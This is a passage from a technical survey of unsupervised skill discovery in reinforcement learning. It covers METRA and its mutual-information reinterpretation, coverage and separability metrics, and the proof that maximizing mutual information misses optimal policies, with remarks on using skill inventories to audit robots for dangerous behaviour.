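Later methods have kept LSD's basic approach but changed the distance. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) divides skill discovery into two main classes, methods that maximize a distance and methods based on mutual information. The distance can depend on the time needed to get from one state to another, on language descriptions, or on how hard a change is to control.

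The 2023 method, Controllability-Aware Skill Discovery (CSD), bases distance on how hard a change is to control. A second network learns to predict the next state from the current one, and CSD assigns a larger distance to changes that the network gives a low probability under the current skills. In the kitchen, opening a sliding cabinet had a large distance at first. Once the robot had learned to do it, the distance fell, and harder tasks such as lifting the kettle became more rewarding. CSD discovered ten of the 13 tasks on average. It still rewards large changes, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss slow-moving skills.

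## METRA and its critics: distance measured in time steps

LSD and CSD both need a useful measure of the distance between two states, and camera images don't provide one. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measured distance by the number of time steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. Its simulated robots learned to move around using only images, which no earlier skill discovery method had achieved.

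Park and colleagues designed METRA (metric-aware abstraction) to cover as much of the state space as possible with a limited set of skills, rather than to reach every state. A legged robot has so many combinations of joint angles and positions that an agent rewarded for novelty can keep finding new poses without leaving its starting area. METRA's list of skills is therefore a deliberately incomplete inventory of what the agent can do.

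### From mutual information to transport costs

The mutual information between states s and skills z is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. The first, p(s,z), describes how often each state and skill occur together. The second, p(s)p(z), describes how often they would occur together if the skill made no difference to the state.

METRA replaces this divergence, which ignores how far apart states are, with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. The result is the Wasserstein dependency measure:

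I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z)).

Suppose two equally likely skills end in states 1 unit apart. To turn the actual pairs of skill and final state into random pairs without changing the skills, half the probability has to move a distance of 1, so the average distance moved is 0.5. If the final states are 40 units apart, the average is 20. The mutual information between skill and final state is ln 2 in both cases.

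Searching through every way of moving the earth is impractical, so Park and colleagues use an equivalent form:

I_W(S;Z) = max over f of { E[f(s,z)] for actual pairs − E[f(s,z)] for random pairs }.

Here f is a scoring function whose values at two inputs differ by at most the distance between them. The best f gives high scores to states paired with the skill that produced them and low scores to random pairs. An agent could use these scores as its reward, but it would have to draw many extra skills at every step for comparison. To avoid this, METRA writes the score as φ(s)·z, scores only the final state of each episode, as VIC does, and centers the skill prior on zero. The term for random pairs then disappears, and the remaining term becomes a sum of per-step rewards, r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, the same reward LSD uses.

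Park and colleagues show that LSD maximizes an approximate Wasserstein dependency measure, using straight-line distance between states. LSD's numbered skills needed zero-centered labels because, in their derivation, the term for random pairs vanishes only if the average label is zero.

### Why time steps suit images

The temporal distance from one state to another is the smallest number of environment steps needed to get there. It depends on how the world works, not on how it appears to the agent's sensors. Repainting the walls of a room changes thousands of pixels in a robot's camera images, but the robot still needs the same number of steps to cross the floor.

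Nobody knows these distances before training, and finding the shortest path between every two states would be a huge task. METRA avoids this by limiting only consecutive states:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1.

Each step covers a latent distance of at most 1, so two states that are 30 steps apart can be at most 30 units apart in latent space. Limiting single steps is therefore enough to limit every distance, and the agent observes single steps all the time.

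Each round of training has four parts:

1. The agent draws a skill for each of eight episodes, runs it and stores the resulting steps.
2. The network φ learns to make latent changes point in the direction of z, with a penalty for steps longer than 1.
3. The weight of the penalty, λ, rises if the steps are too long and falls if they stay within the limit.
4. Soft actor-critic trains the policy to earn more of the reward r.

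### Leaving out leg poses

An ant can rearrange its legs in a few time steps, but crossing a field takes hundreds. METRA therefore gives little reward for varying the ant's pose, however different the poses look. The paper gives the example of a set of skills for running in all directions, "not necessarily covering every possible leg pose."

Park and colleagues compare their method to principal component analysis, which summarizes data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. They prove that a simplified version of METRA is equivalent to it. This version squares the objective and assumes that φ is linear, that temporal distances behave like straight-line distances and that the reachable states fill an ellipsoid. Suppose the ellipsoid extends 100 steps from its center to the east and west, 90 to the north and south, and 5 in the direction of changing leg poses. Each dimension of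 z can capture one direction, which adds the square of the ellipsoid's extent in that direction to the score. With two dimensions, capturing both directions of travel scores 100² + 90² = 18,100. Replacing north–south travel with leg poses would score only 100² + 5² = 10,025.

The real experiments followed this pattern. When z had two dimensions, φ learned to represent horizontal position, both for an ant with full state observations and for a humanoid with only image observations. DADS imposes the same restriction by hand through its x-y prior, while METRA derives it from the robot's dynamics and so can find position even when no engineer has identified it in the data.

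Park and colleagues trained METRA with up to four continuous dimensions and up to 24 numbered skills, and found that larger skill spaces generally produced more varied behavior. With numbered skills, the robots also learned backflips and static postures. As in DIAYN, the size the designer chooses therefore affects which behaviors are left out, but METRA gives priority to behaviors that take the agent furthest, measured in time steps.

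Temporal distance is sometimes a poor measure of importance. Knocking a vase off a table might take a robot five steps, while putting it back together is impossible. Latent distances are the same in both directions, so METRA has to use the shorter of the two temporal distances, and it treats the broken vase as at most five steps away. Someone checking a robot for dangerous abilities would probably want breaking the vase near the top of the list. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too restrictive where many actions are hard to reverse, and suggest using an asymmetric distance.

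METRA also favors straight paths through latent space. As in LSD, the rewards for a round trip cancel, so a skill that makes the robot run a lap earns nothing overall.

### Robots that see only images

Park and colleagues tested METRA on five simulated environments. The ant and half-cheetah received ordinary state variables. The Quadruped (a four-legged robot), a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only color images of 64 by 64 pixels. Episodes lasted 400 steps for the Quadruped and the humanoid, and z had four dimensions for the Quadruped and two for the humanoid.

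The METRA paper compares METRA with 11 earlier methods and trains it eight times in each environment. METRA was the only method that learned varied ways of moving around in the image-based Quadruped and Humanoid environments, and it did so in all eight runs. DIAYN, CIC and LSD failed to explore these environments. The paper leaves DADS out of these tests because its model would have had to predict the whole next image.

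The METRA paper used a more generous measure for methods that explore without learning skills, counting every place they visited at any point in training. Given the same computing time as METRA, these methods did fairly well in the kitchen but failed to explore fully with the image-based humanoid, or even with the ant that received its state directly. METRA had the highest coverage in most environments.

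The METRA paper also tested whether the robots could reach goals without further training, choosing z as LSD does. The goals lay up to 15 units away along each axis for the quadruped and up to 10 for the humanoid. On all five tasks, METRA did better than DIAYN, LSD and LEXA, a method that trains one policy to explore and another to reach goals.

The floor's color changed gradually, so the images contained information about the robots' positions. On a plain floor, images from different places might have looked identical, and φ could not have separated them. METRA doesn't need anyone to identify the position variables, but it can only list differences that the agent's sensors detect.

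### A mutual information account of METRA

Zheng and colleagues disagreed with the conclusion, suggested by METRA's success, that mutual information was the wrong objective. They analyzed how METRA trains φ and how it trains the policy, and found something closely related to mutual information in both.

In theory, METRA limits the latent length of every step. But its algorithm uses a single penalty weight for all steps, so Zheng and colleagues argue that it limits the average squared length instead. After they trained the ant for 20 million steps, the squared length averaged 0.988 over 10,000 transitions, close to the predicted 1. Individual values varied, which they took as evidence that the limit doesn't hold for every step. Their analysis ignores a cap in METRA's algorithm, under which a short step can make up for only 0.001 of the excess from longer ones, so it may make the limit look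 looser than it is.

With the average limit, the training objective for φ resembles a contrastive bound, a lower bound on mutual information that rewards a network for matching things that belong together and separating things that don't. Writing u for the latent change φ(s′) − φ(s), and z′ for a random skill, the bound is

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[u·z] − E[log E(exp(u·z′))].

The first term is large when a change points toward the skill that produced it. The second lowers the score if the change also matches random skills. When u is short, the inner logarithm is approximately ‖u‖² ÷ (2d), where d is the number of dimensions of z, so subtracting it works like METRA's penalty on squared length. For the ant, with d = 2, the predicted rise in the logarithm is 0.25 for each unit of squared length, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.23.

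The policy's reward contains only u·z. Compared with the bound, it leaves out the subtraction, which amounts to adding an extra term:

policy objective = bound + E[log E(exp(u·z′))].

If d = 2 and a step moves the ant a distance of 1 in latent space in the direction of z, its reward is 1, with about 0.76 coming from the bound and 0.24 from the extra term. The extra term grows with the length of the latent change, whatever its direction, so it encourages the ant to explore. On this account, METRA maximizes mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

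Zheng and colleagues also relate the policy objective to an information bottleneck, which keeps the information in a transition about the skill and compresses the rest. That fits the missing leg poses, since a compressed record of an ant walking north hardly needs its knee angles.

### Contrastive successor features

If this account is right, a method that uses the contrastive bound directly should do as well as METRA. Zheng and colleagues built one, called contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ on the bound, with five times the usual weight on the second term, and needs no adjustable penalty. CSF keeps METRA's reward for the policy but changes the critic, the network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Instead of a single number, CSF's critic outputs a vector, known as successor features, that predicts the total future change in φ. The dot product of this vector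 and z gives the expected reward.

CSF was run ten times in each of METRA's five environments and in Robobin, where a robot arm receives images and can reach for and push objects. CSF covered about as many states as METRA in four of the six environments, far more in Robobin and fewer with the quadruped. The goal-reaching tests measured how long the robot stayed at its goal, because measuring only whether it got there would also count a robot that ran straight past. On this measure, CSF did better than METRA with the ant and somewhat worse with the quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen arm.

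Their ablations, in which they changed one ingredient at a time and trained the ant again, tested the account more directly:

- Replacing METRA's objective for φ with the contrastive bound made no difference to its coverage.
- Putting the subtracted term back into the policy's reward stopped CSF from discovering skills.
- Replacing the product u·z in the bound with any of three other ways of scoring a match ruined CSF's performance.

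The first result shows that METRA's φ doesn't need the Wasserstein distance, at least for the ant. But the second result supports the original complaint about mutual information, because maximizing the bound alone did not get the ant moving. Both sides now have working methods that reward long movements through a learned space, and they disagree mostly about how to explain that reward.

CSF and METRA are both sensitive to the number of dimensions in z, CSF more so, and the best number varies between robots. For the humanoid, CSF used eight dimensions and METRA two. Neither method worked reliably in a MiniHack game where the agent had to find its way between five rooms whose layout changed, and Zheng and colleagues don't know which feature of the game caused the trouble. Their experiments also don't test whether the skills cover everything the agent can do. CSF matches METRA on travel and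 on a few known tasks, so it may leave out the same poses and tricks.

### What coverage scores count

Most of these comparisons use state coverage. For the ant, Quadruped and humanoid, Park and colleagues counted the floor squares that the robot entered, as in the tests of LSD. The squares had sides of 1 unit, and each of 48 random skills ran for one episode. The half-cheetah moves along a line, so they counted segments of it instead. In the kitchen they counted how many of six chosen tasks the arm completed, such as opening the microwave or flipping the light switch.

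This is a fair test of how well a robot learned to travel, but a robot can score high with very few kinds of behavior. An ant with one gait that it can steer in any direction will enter many squares. It will score higher than an ant that knows 48 different jumps, spins and flips but performs them all in one square, even though the second ant has the larger repertoire.

The sample can also miss rare skills. If 1 percent of the values of z make the robot throw itself onto its back, 48 random draws will miss that behavior 62 percent of the time. Even when the sample includes it, the score doesn't change unless the robot lands in a new square.

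The choice of what to count can change which method looks best. Le Tolguenec and colleagues, whose maze results appeared earlier, also compared METRA with other methods on three robot tasks. They counted gripper positions for a reaching arm, puck positions for an arm that slides a puck, and joint and hinge angles for a finger that turns an object. The table shows each method's average coverage as a share of the highest coverage reached in any run.

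| Method | Reaching arm | Turning finger | Sliding puck |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADS | 88.6% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| CSD | 70.8% | 93.0% | 65.1% |
| METRA | 68.7% | 80.0% | 50.7% |
| DIAYN | 68.2% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| LSD | 54.5% | 72.7% | 63.5% |

METRA far outperformed DIAYN with the finger, but the two did about the same with the arm and the puck. Across all six tasks in the study, including the mazes, METRA ranked between third and seventh of eight methods. With only five runs per method, the small differences mean little. Each method also had just six skills, which may have limited METRA's performance, since the original METRA experiments used 24 for the kitchen.

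The choice of robots also matters. LEADS, the researchers' own method, came first or tied for first on five of the six tasks. But in a separate test it performed poorly on the half-cheetah, because its network could not estimate how often each skill visited each state. A comparison on METRA's environments might have produced a very different ranking.

### Using several scores at once

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a single score can't describe a set of skills. They proposed four:

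- State coverage measures how far apart the visited states are, using the distance from each state to its neighbors, so nobody has to draw a grid.
- Mutual information, calculated from the same kind of distances, measures how well the states reveal the skill.
- Least separability looks at each skill on its own, measures how well the states reveal whether that skill is running, and reports the lowest result.
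- Median separability reports the middle result.

Least separability can expose duplicates that barely affect mutual information. Suppose an agent has ten equally likely skills, but the tenth duplicates one of the other nine, which are all distinct. The duplication lowers the effective number of skills by 13 percent, from 10 to about 8.7. It lowers the separability of each of the two matching skills by 43 percent, from 0.33 to 0.19 nats. An engineer who wants an inventory without repeats would find separability more useful.

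In an experiment with the ant, Yang and colleagues showed how coverage can mislead. They compared the original DADS program with SMM, a method that tries to visit all states equally often, combined with DIAYN's reward. SMM's coverage was 97 percent of DADS's, but its mutual information was only half as high. SMM also beat the researchers' own method, which switches between several exploration rewards during training, on coverage, 2,417 to 2,271. But their method scored higher on least separability and did better when the ant had to use its skills to reach chosen destinations.

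Across the six methods in that experiment, least separability correlated at 0.99 with success at reaching destinations, compared with 0.91 for coverage. Six methods and one kind of task are too few to show that least separability is the better score in general. All four scores need direct access to the state, so Yang and colleagues leave image-based robots like METRA's to future work.

Using all four would help with distinctness much more than with completeness. Each is calculated from the states the skills visit, so a behavior that no skill performs doesn't directly affect any of them. Adding a missing behavior that reached new states would raise coverage, but no one could tell from the score beforehand that anything was missing.

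### Extending METRA

METRA draws its skills evenly from all directions, so it keeps practicing those it has already mastered. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directs practice toward skills that are still improving. Its method, RSD, calculates the difference in a skill's expected reward between the current policy and the previous version. The paper calls this difference regret, and RSD trains a second network to propose skills with high regret. RSD keeps several past versions of this network, because with only one the agent tended to forget older skills.

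RSD also makes use of the length of z, which METRA ignores. Each z is a destination in a latent space of limited size, and the reward is the progress made toward it:

r = ‖z − φ(s)‖ − ‖z − φ(s′)‖.

If a step brings the agent from 0.80 to 0.75 units from its destination, the agent earns a reward of 0.05. Skills can now include short trips as well as long ones. Zhang and colleagues report a 15 percent improvement over existing methods in complex environments when agents used their skills without further training.

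Regret can be low, though, either because the agent has mastered a skill or because it has not begun to learn it. In both cases the expected reward stays the same from one round to the next. RSD also keeps new skills close to states the agent has already seen. It is therefore better at extending a list of skills from its existing entries than at finding an isolated behavior that takes long practice before any progress shows.

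METRA must learn separately how an ant walks north and how it walks east, even though the two behaviors differ only in direction. Another extension, *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), builds rotational symmetry into the networks, so that rotating both the state and the skill by some angle rotates the resulting behavior by the same angle. The paper proves that this doesn't lower the best achievable Wasserstein score if the environment, starting states, skill prior and distance are all symmetric. In both state-based and image-based tests, the method covered more ground than a strong earlier distance-maximizing method.

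Symmetry could make an inventory easier to read, because "walks in any direction" can replace a long list of separate walks. It could also hide a fault. If a real robot has a weak leg, it may turn left more easily than right. The proof then no longer applies, and an inspector would have to test the directions separately.

The resources needed for training limit how large a skill space researchers can try. With the Quadruped and humanoid, METRA made only one training update for every 16 steps of experience, and Park and colleagues saw this inefficient use of data as a weakness. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, from July 2026, addresses this problem while still rewarding each skill for moving far in its own direction. If training took fewer resources, an engineer could give METRA more dimensions and recover some of the poses that a small space leaves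 out, but still couldn't tell from the coverage score when the space was large enough.

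## A proof that mutual information leaves out optimal behaviors

Coverage scores don't identify which behaviors a set of skills lacks, but a proof can show that some must be missing. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that even an agent that maximizes I(S;Z) perfectly will generally leave out behaviors that are optimal for some task. Longer training or a larger network won't solve this, because the problem lies in the objective. Eysenbach and Levine had earlier helped develop DIAYN.

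### Policies as points

In an environment with a finite number of states, |S|, a policy's state distribution is a list of |S| numbers that add up to one, so each policy is a point in |S|-dimensional space. With three states, these points lie in a triangle where each corner represents spending all the time in one state. The environment's dynamics usually make part of this triangle unreachable.

*Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states and three actions, where the next state depends only on the action. The table shows how the agent divides its time among the states if it always takes the same action.

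| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Always a₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Always a₃ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

These three points are the corners of a smaller triangle that contains every state distribution the agent can produce. To reach a point between two corners, the agent can pick one of the two policies at random before each episode. It can also get there with a single policy that makes a fresh choice at every step. For a mixture with a share λ of the first policy, it follows that policy in state s with probability

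w(s) = λp₁(s) ÷ [λp₁(s) + (1 − λ)p₂(s)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two state distributions. An even mixture of "always a₁" and "always a₂" takes a₁ half the time in state 1, seven eighths of the time in state 2 and one eighth in state 3. The resulting state distribution is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), exactly halfway between the two.

With more states, the triangle becomes a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides and corners called vertices. The sides are flat because the dynamics impose linear equations. The time an agent spends in a state has to match how often it starts there or arrives from elsewhere:

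p(s′) = (1 − γ)p₀(s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) p(s,a).

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting states, γ discounts later visits, and the sum runs over all states and actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves the polytope property for long-run state distributions and traces the idea to a method for optimizing policies that Manne published in 1960.

### Why the vertices matter

If a reward depends only on the state, a policy's score is the average of the reward over its state distribution. The score changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the polytope, so no interior point can beat every vertex. Eysenbach and colleagues draw on two facts from convex geometry:

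- For every state-based reward, at least one of the best policies lies at a vertex.
- For every vertex, there is a state-based reward that a policy at that vertex maximizes.

In the example, with a reward of 1 for being in state 1, "always a₃" scores 0.4 and the other two policies score 0.2 each. Rewarding state 2 makes "always a₁" the best policy, and rewarding state 3 makes "always a₂" the best.

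Eysenbach and colleagues use these facts to define the vertex discovery problem: find the smallest set of policies that includes at least one at every vertex. This is the closest the field has come to a formal definition of a complete inventory. A solution would contain a best policy for every state-based reward, and the agent could produce any achievable state distribution by mixing the policies in the set. Because the set must be as small as possible, it would have no duplicates.

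### Where the learned skills lie

Mutual information has a third form, besides the two lines in terms of entropy:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) KL(p(s|z) ‖ p(s)).

It is the average divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution of all the skills. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine an algorithm that can choose from every possible policy and assign each one a probability. The policies with a probability above zero are its skills. The argument then has three steps:

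1. Every skill lies at a vertex. A skill inside the polytope is a mixture of vertices, and replacing it with those vertices, in the same proportions, leaves the average where it was. But the vertices are farther from the average than the mixture was, so the mutual information rises.
2. All the skills are equally far from the average, and no other policy is farther. If one policy were farther away than the rest, the algorithm could raise the mutual information by giving it more probability. Any vertex closer to the average gets a probability of zero.
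3. There are at most |S| different skills. The average has |S| − 1 unknown numbers, because they must add up to one, and the shared distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation stating that it lies at that distance. After |S| skills, the equations fix all the unknowns, and a further vertex could satisfy its own equation only by coincidence.

The number of vertices can be far larger. A deterministic policy chooses one action for each state, so with |A| actions there are |A|^|S| such policies, and Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which each has its own vertex. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 vertices, but maximizing mutual information yields at most 10 distinct skills. Adding more labels or making z continuous doesn't help, because the extra values of z only duplicate existing skills.

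The figure of a million is an upper limit. Yang and colleagues' example has 3³ = 27 deterministic policies but only three vertices, because most of the policies have state distributions that are mixtures of those at the vertices. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that every deterministic policy lies at a vertex if the distribution also records the actions, so the same example would then have 27 vertices.

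Including actions in the mutual information raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills. That makes nine in the three-state example and 40 in the larger one, which is still far too few. The extra skills may not add new state distributions. In one case Eysenbach and colleagues calculated, skills covered three of the six vertices of the state polytope whether or not the objective included actions.

### Two skills where three are possible

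An agent may learn fewer than |S| skills. Eysenbach and colleagues show an environment with three states where maximizing mutual information yields only two skills, and Yang and colleagues' example works the same way. Mutual information is highest when "always a₁" and "always a₂" each have a probability of one half. Their average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and both are 0.253 nats from it. "Always a₃" is only 0.105 nats away, so it gets no probability.

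If the algorithm gave "always a₃" a probability of 10 percent, the mutual information would fall from 0.253 to 0.237 nats and the effective number of skills from 1.29 to 1.27, even though the list had gained a different behavior. The new skill overlaps so much with the others that it makes the whole set harder to tell apart.

If state 1 were a dangerous part of a factory floor, a safety inspector who looked only at the two learned skills could conclude that the robot can spend at most 20 percent of its time there, when it can spend 40 percent. Combining the skills wouldn't reveal this either. Both a₁ and a₂ lead to state 1 with a probability of 0.2, so switching between them, even at every step, can't raise the figure.

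Eysenbach and colleagues also tried replacing mutual information with a long list of simple tasks. They trained one policy for each state-action pair, rewarding it only for taking that action in that state. In an environment with three states and two actions, none of these policies was optimal for the task of being in either state 1 or state 2. The best strategy was to stay in whichever of the two states the agent already occupied, but each trained policy was optimized to repeat one particular transition. A set of narrow tests can therefore cover every individual step an agent can take and still miss a simple behavior.

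### How much of the proof applies to robots

The limit of |S| skills matters little in practice for a robot. DIAYN's ant observes 111 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 2.6 × 10³³ states. The agent would run out of the skill labels its designer chose long before it reached that limit.

But the three-state example shows that behaviors can be missing even when the limit isn't reached. This is because, by the second step of the argument, maximizing mutual information can leave out vertices near the average in favor of those farther away. The same could plausibly happen in a continuous environment, although the proof covers only finite ones.

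The proof also assumes that the algorithm can represent every policy and find the exact maximum. A real network shares its weights among all its skills and may be unable to represent some policies. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this could leave holes in the polytope or split it in two, and they don't settle whether practical methods learn even fewer skills. Unlike the algorithm in the proof, DIAYN also gives a bonus for random actions, which tends to draw skills away from the vertices, where deterministic policies lie. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why DIAYN's ant never learned to run straight ahead. Poor exploration or the small number of labels may have been the cause.

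The counting step assumes that no more than |S| vertices lie at the same distance from the average. Environments with a lot of symmetry can violate this assumption, and an agent could then learn more than |S| skills. Yang and colleagues drop the assumption and show that several sets of skills can then maximize mutual information, all with the same average. Some of these sets contain skills that are close together, which makes them worse inventories.

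A fixed uniform prior, which DIAYN uses, can even force an agent to learn duplicate skills. Yang and colleagues describe a polytope with five vertices, four of them at the maximum distance. An agent with four equally likely skills maximizes mutual information by putting two skills at one vertex and two at another, because no other choice gives the required average.

The restriction to state-based rewards is easier to work around. If a task depends on actions, the designer can add the previous action to the state. For a task such as running clockwise laps, the state may need to include a longer record of the past, which multiplies the number of states and can greatly increase the number of vertices.

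### The best starting point for learning

"Always a₃" is missing from the example because it is close to the average. Eysenbach and colleagues' main theorem shows that this helps an agent that keeps learning.

The theorem imagines an adversary who chooses a reward after the agent has finished its unsupervised training. The agent starts from a state distribution p and moves to a new one, p*, at a cost of

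regret + KL(p* ‖ p).

Regret is the gap between the agent's new score and the best possible score, and the second term penalizes the agent for moving far from where it started. According to the theorem, the starting point with the smallest worst-case sum of these two terms is the average state distribution of the skills that maximize mutual information, and that sum equals the mutual information. The agent starts from this average by drawing a skill at random, using the learned probabilities, and running it.

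The proof starts from the agent's best response to a given reward r, which is to make p*(s) proportional to p(s)e^r(s). To drive the agent toward a policy with state distribution p⁺, the adversary's most damaging reward is log p⁺(s) − log p(s), up to a constant. The agent's best response is then to move all the way to p⁺, which leaves zero regret but incurs a penalty of KL(p⁺ ‖ p). The adversary will therefore choose the policy farthest from the starting distribution p, so the agent should choose p to make that largest distance as small as possible. A classic result in information theory shows that the best p is the average of the state distributions of the skills that maximize mutual information.

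In the three-state example, an agent that starts from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) incurs a penalty of at most 0.253 nats, and every other starting point has a higher worst-case penalty.

This kind of learning is idealized. It amounts to one perfect step of natural gradient descent, which here measures the size of a change by its effect on the distribution of states. A real agent changes its network's weights and has to explore to find out how each change affects the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model is somewhat unrealistic and suggest designing skills for more realistic kinds of learning.

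Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills, not the average, and train it further. They measure how much adaptation this requires by the divergence from the starting skill to the target. By that measure, "always a₃" is 0.34 nats from either learned skill but only 0.09 from their average. They also prove that among sets of skills with the same mutual information, greater separability gives a tighter limit on the worst-case divergence. This result assumes that the environment has many states and that the target is far from the average.

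For an inventory, the positive theorem gives some assurance that the agent could learn the missing behaviors with further training. That is useful to an engineer who wants to teach a robot new tasks. An inspector may find it less comforting, since a dangerous behavior could be missing from the list but easy to learn.

### Rewarding distance between skills

*Wasserstein Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaced mutual information with the Wasserstein distance before METRA did. It rewarded policies for the distance between their state distributions.

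He et al. train a separate network for each policy and reward each policy for its distance from the nearest other policy. They can calculate this distance only at the end of an episode, so they divide it among the states the policy visited, giving more to states that are farther from the other policy's states. The table compares the average distance between these policies with the averages for DIAYN and DADS, which also had a separate network for each policy.

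| Robot | He and colleagues | DIAYN | DADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 39.2 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 8.6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Humanoid | 557 | 280 | 421 |

In eight of these nine cases, a classifier identified the policy from its states at least 97 percent of the time. The exception was DADS with the ant, at 79 percent. DIAYN's policies were about as easy to tell apart as those of He and colleagues, although DIAYN's were much closer together. The comparison favors He and colleagues' method, since it was the only one trained to maximize the distance in the table.

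He and colleagues can also add policies one at a time, without choosing the number in advance. In their tests, new policies tended to reach new areas and gradually filled the space. An engineer could keep adding policies until the latest ones reached no new areas, which would be a partial check on completeness.

*Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) instead rewards a skill for moving far from its starting states. In a grid world and a continuous environment with four rooms, the resulting skills traveled farther than those of VIC-style methods.

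Yang and colleagues show that rewarding distance between skills can recover the missing skill in the three-state example. If the distance between two skills is the amount of probability that must move between states to turn one skill's state distribution into the other's, "always a₁" and "always a₂" are 0.6 apart, and "always a₃" is 0.4 from each of them. Their objective, WSEP, adds up the distances between all pairs of skills, counting each pair twice. Two copies of "always a₁" plus one of "always a₂" score 2.4, while the three different policies score 2.8.

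WSEP can still miss a vertex. When two vertices are close together and the others are far away, duplicating a distant vertex can add more to the total than including the missing one would.

### Algorithms that find every vertex

To rule out duplicates, Yang and colleagues designed a second method, PWSEP, which learns one skill at a time. Each new skill maximizes its Wasserstein distance to the nearest mixture of the earlier ones. A vertex cannot be a mixture of other points in the polytope, so an undiscovered vertex always has a distance above zero. They prove that each round finds a new vertex until none remain.

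In the three-state example, "always a₃" is 0.2 away from the nearest mixture of "always a₁" and "always a₂", so PWSEP would add it to the list. Every policy is then a mixture of the three skills, so the largest possible distance is zero. This distance tests whether the list is complete, which none of the coverage or mutual information scores do.

However, the test depends on finding the largest distance, which a real optimizer may miss. When Yang and colleagues tried PWSEP in a branching maze, the last skill moved away from the others instead of heading down an unexplored branch. They suspect that it had converged to a local optimum. If the optimizer misses a distant policy, an incomplete list could therefore look complete. Even a perfect optimizer would have to train more than a million policies if the 10-state environment had its full number of vertices.

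Yang and colleagues say an earlier algorithm, SFOLS, was the first to solve vertex discovery with a finite number of skills, though it may learn more policies than there are vertices. Alegre and two colleagues designed SFOLS to prepare an agent for every task whose reward is a weighted sum of certain features, such as speed or energy use. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that the number of policies this requires often grows exponentially with the number of features.

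Their newer method learns a smaller set of policies and a controller that decides in each state how to combine them. Alegre and colleagues prove that the combinations include an optimal policy for every task of this kind. An inventory could be much shorter if it listed only these basic policies, but a reader wouldn't know what the combinations do. Someone also has to choose the features, and a behavior that doesn't affect any of them won't be listed.

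### When diverse skills reveal the true state

Skills can also be incomplete in the sense that they don't vary the environment enough for an agent to learn how it is structured. A robot with a camera receives images, while its true state consists of quantities such as position and orientation. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether skill discovery can recover those quantities. They analyzed contrastive successor features (CSF), the method that Zheng and colleagues built to match METRA. They proved that, under certain conditions, its network φ satisfies

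φ(o) = As,

where o is the observation, s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix. If A can be inverted, each true quantity is simply a weighted sum of the network's outputs. The main conditions are:

- The skill vectors point in enough directions to span the whole state space.
- A perfect discriminator could identify the skill from any single change of state.
- Every step changes the state by the same amount. The changes cluster around the direction of the skill and, over all the skills, point evenly in every direction.
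- Different states always produce different observations.
- Training finds the best possible solution.

The third condition is hard to meet. An ant can't rise into the air as easily as it walks forward, so its changes of state don't point evenly in every direction. Reizinger and colleagues support this condition with earlier measurements, but those were of the features that CSF had learned, not the true states.

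The method nevertheless worked fairly well in simulation. When the half-cheetah, the ant and the quadruped received their state directly, a linear function of the learned features closely matched the true state. For a quadruped that saw only images, the features still matched well, but the changes from one step to the next matched only moderately. Giving the ant a small, fixed set of skills reduced its coverage and the quality of the match. The match was also worse when φ had fewer dimensions than the state, although the ant still did well on new tasks.

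The result could make an inventory easier to read. If an engineer can estimate A in a simulator where the true state is known, they can translate each skill vector into a description such as "forward and slightly to the left". But the result doesn't make the inventory complete, because a small set of skills can span the state space and still leave out nearly every vertex.

### Should an audit list optimal policies?

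An auditor with a complete list of vertices could find the exact worst case for any danger that depends only on which states the agent visits, because the worst policy lies at a vertex and would therefore have the highest score on the list. Maximizing mutual information can't guarantee this, even in an environment with three states.

But the polytope depends only on the environment, the agent's body and the starting states. It describes what some controller could do with that body, the widest sense of "can do". A trained controller with fixed inputs is a single point in it, and the list doesn't show where that point is. In the three-state example, the complete list shows that a robot could spend 40 percent of its time in the dangerous state, but a particular controller might spend 21 percent or 39 percent there.

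Harmful behavior also doesn't have to be optimal for anything. If a warehouse robot delivers packages and occasionally blocks a fire exit, its state distribution may lie well inside the polytope, so a list of vertices would not include it. The auditor could describe that distribution as a mixture of the listed vertices, but only after observing the robot.

An auditor who already knows which danger to look for can turn it into a reward and train one policy to maximize it, without making a list. The list is meant for dangers that nobody has thought of, but finding them could require a person to look through as many as a million policies in an environment with only 10 states. Most of those policies would be optimal only for rewards that no one would choose. Completeness in this sense is therefore a good goal for someone who wants to know the limits of a robot's body, but an audit of a particular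 controller has to start with what that controller does with the inputs it will receive in use.

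## Skill discovery guided by people and by safety rules

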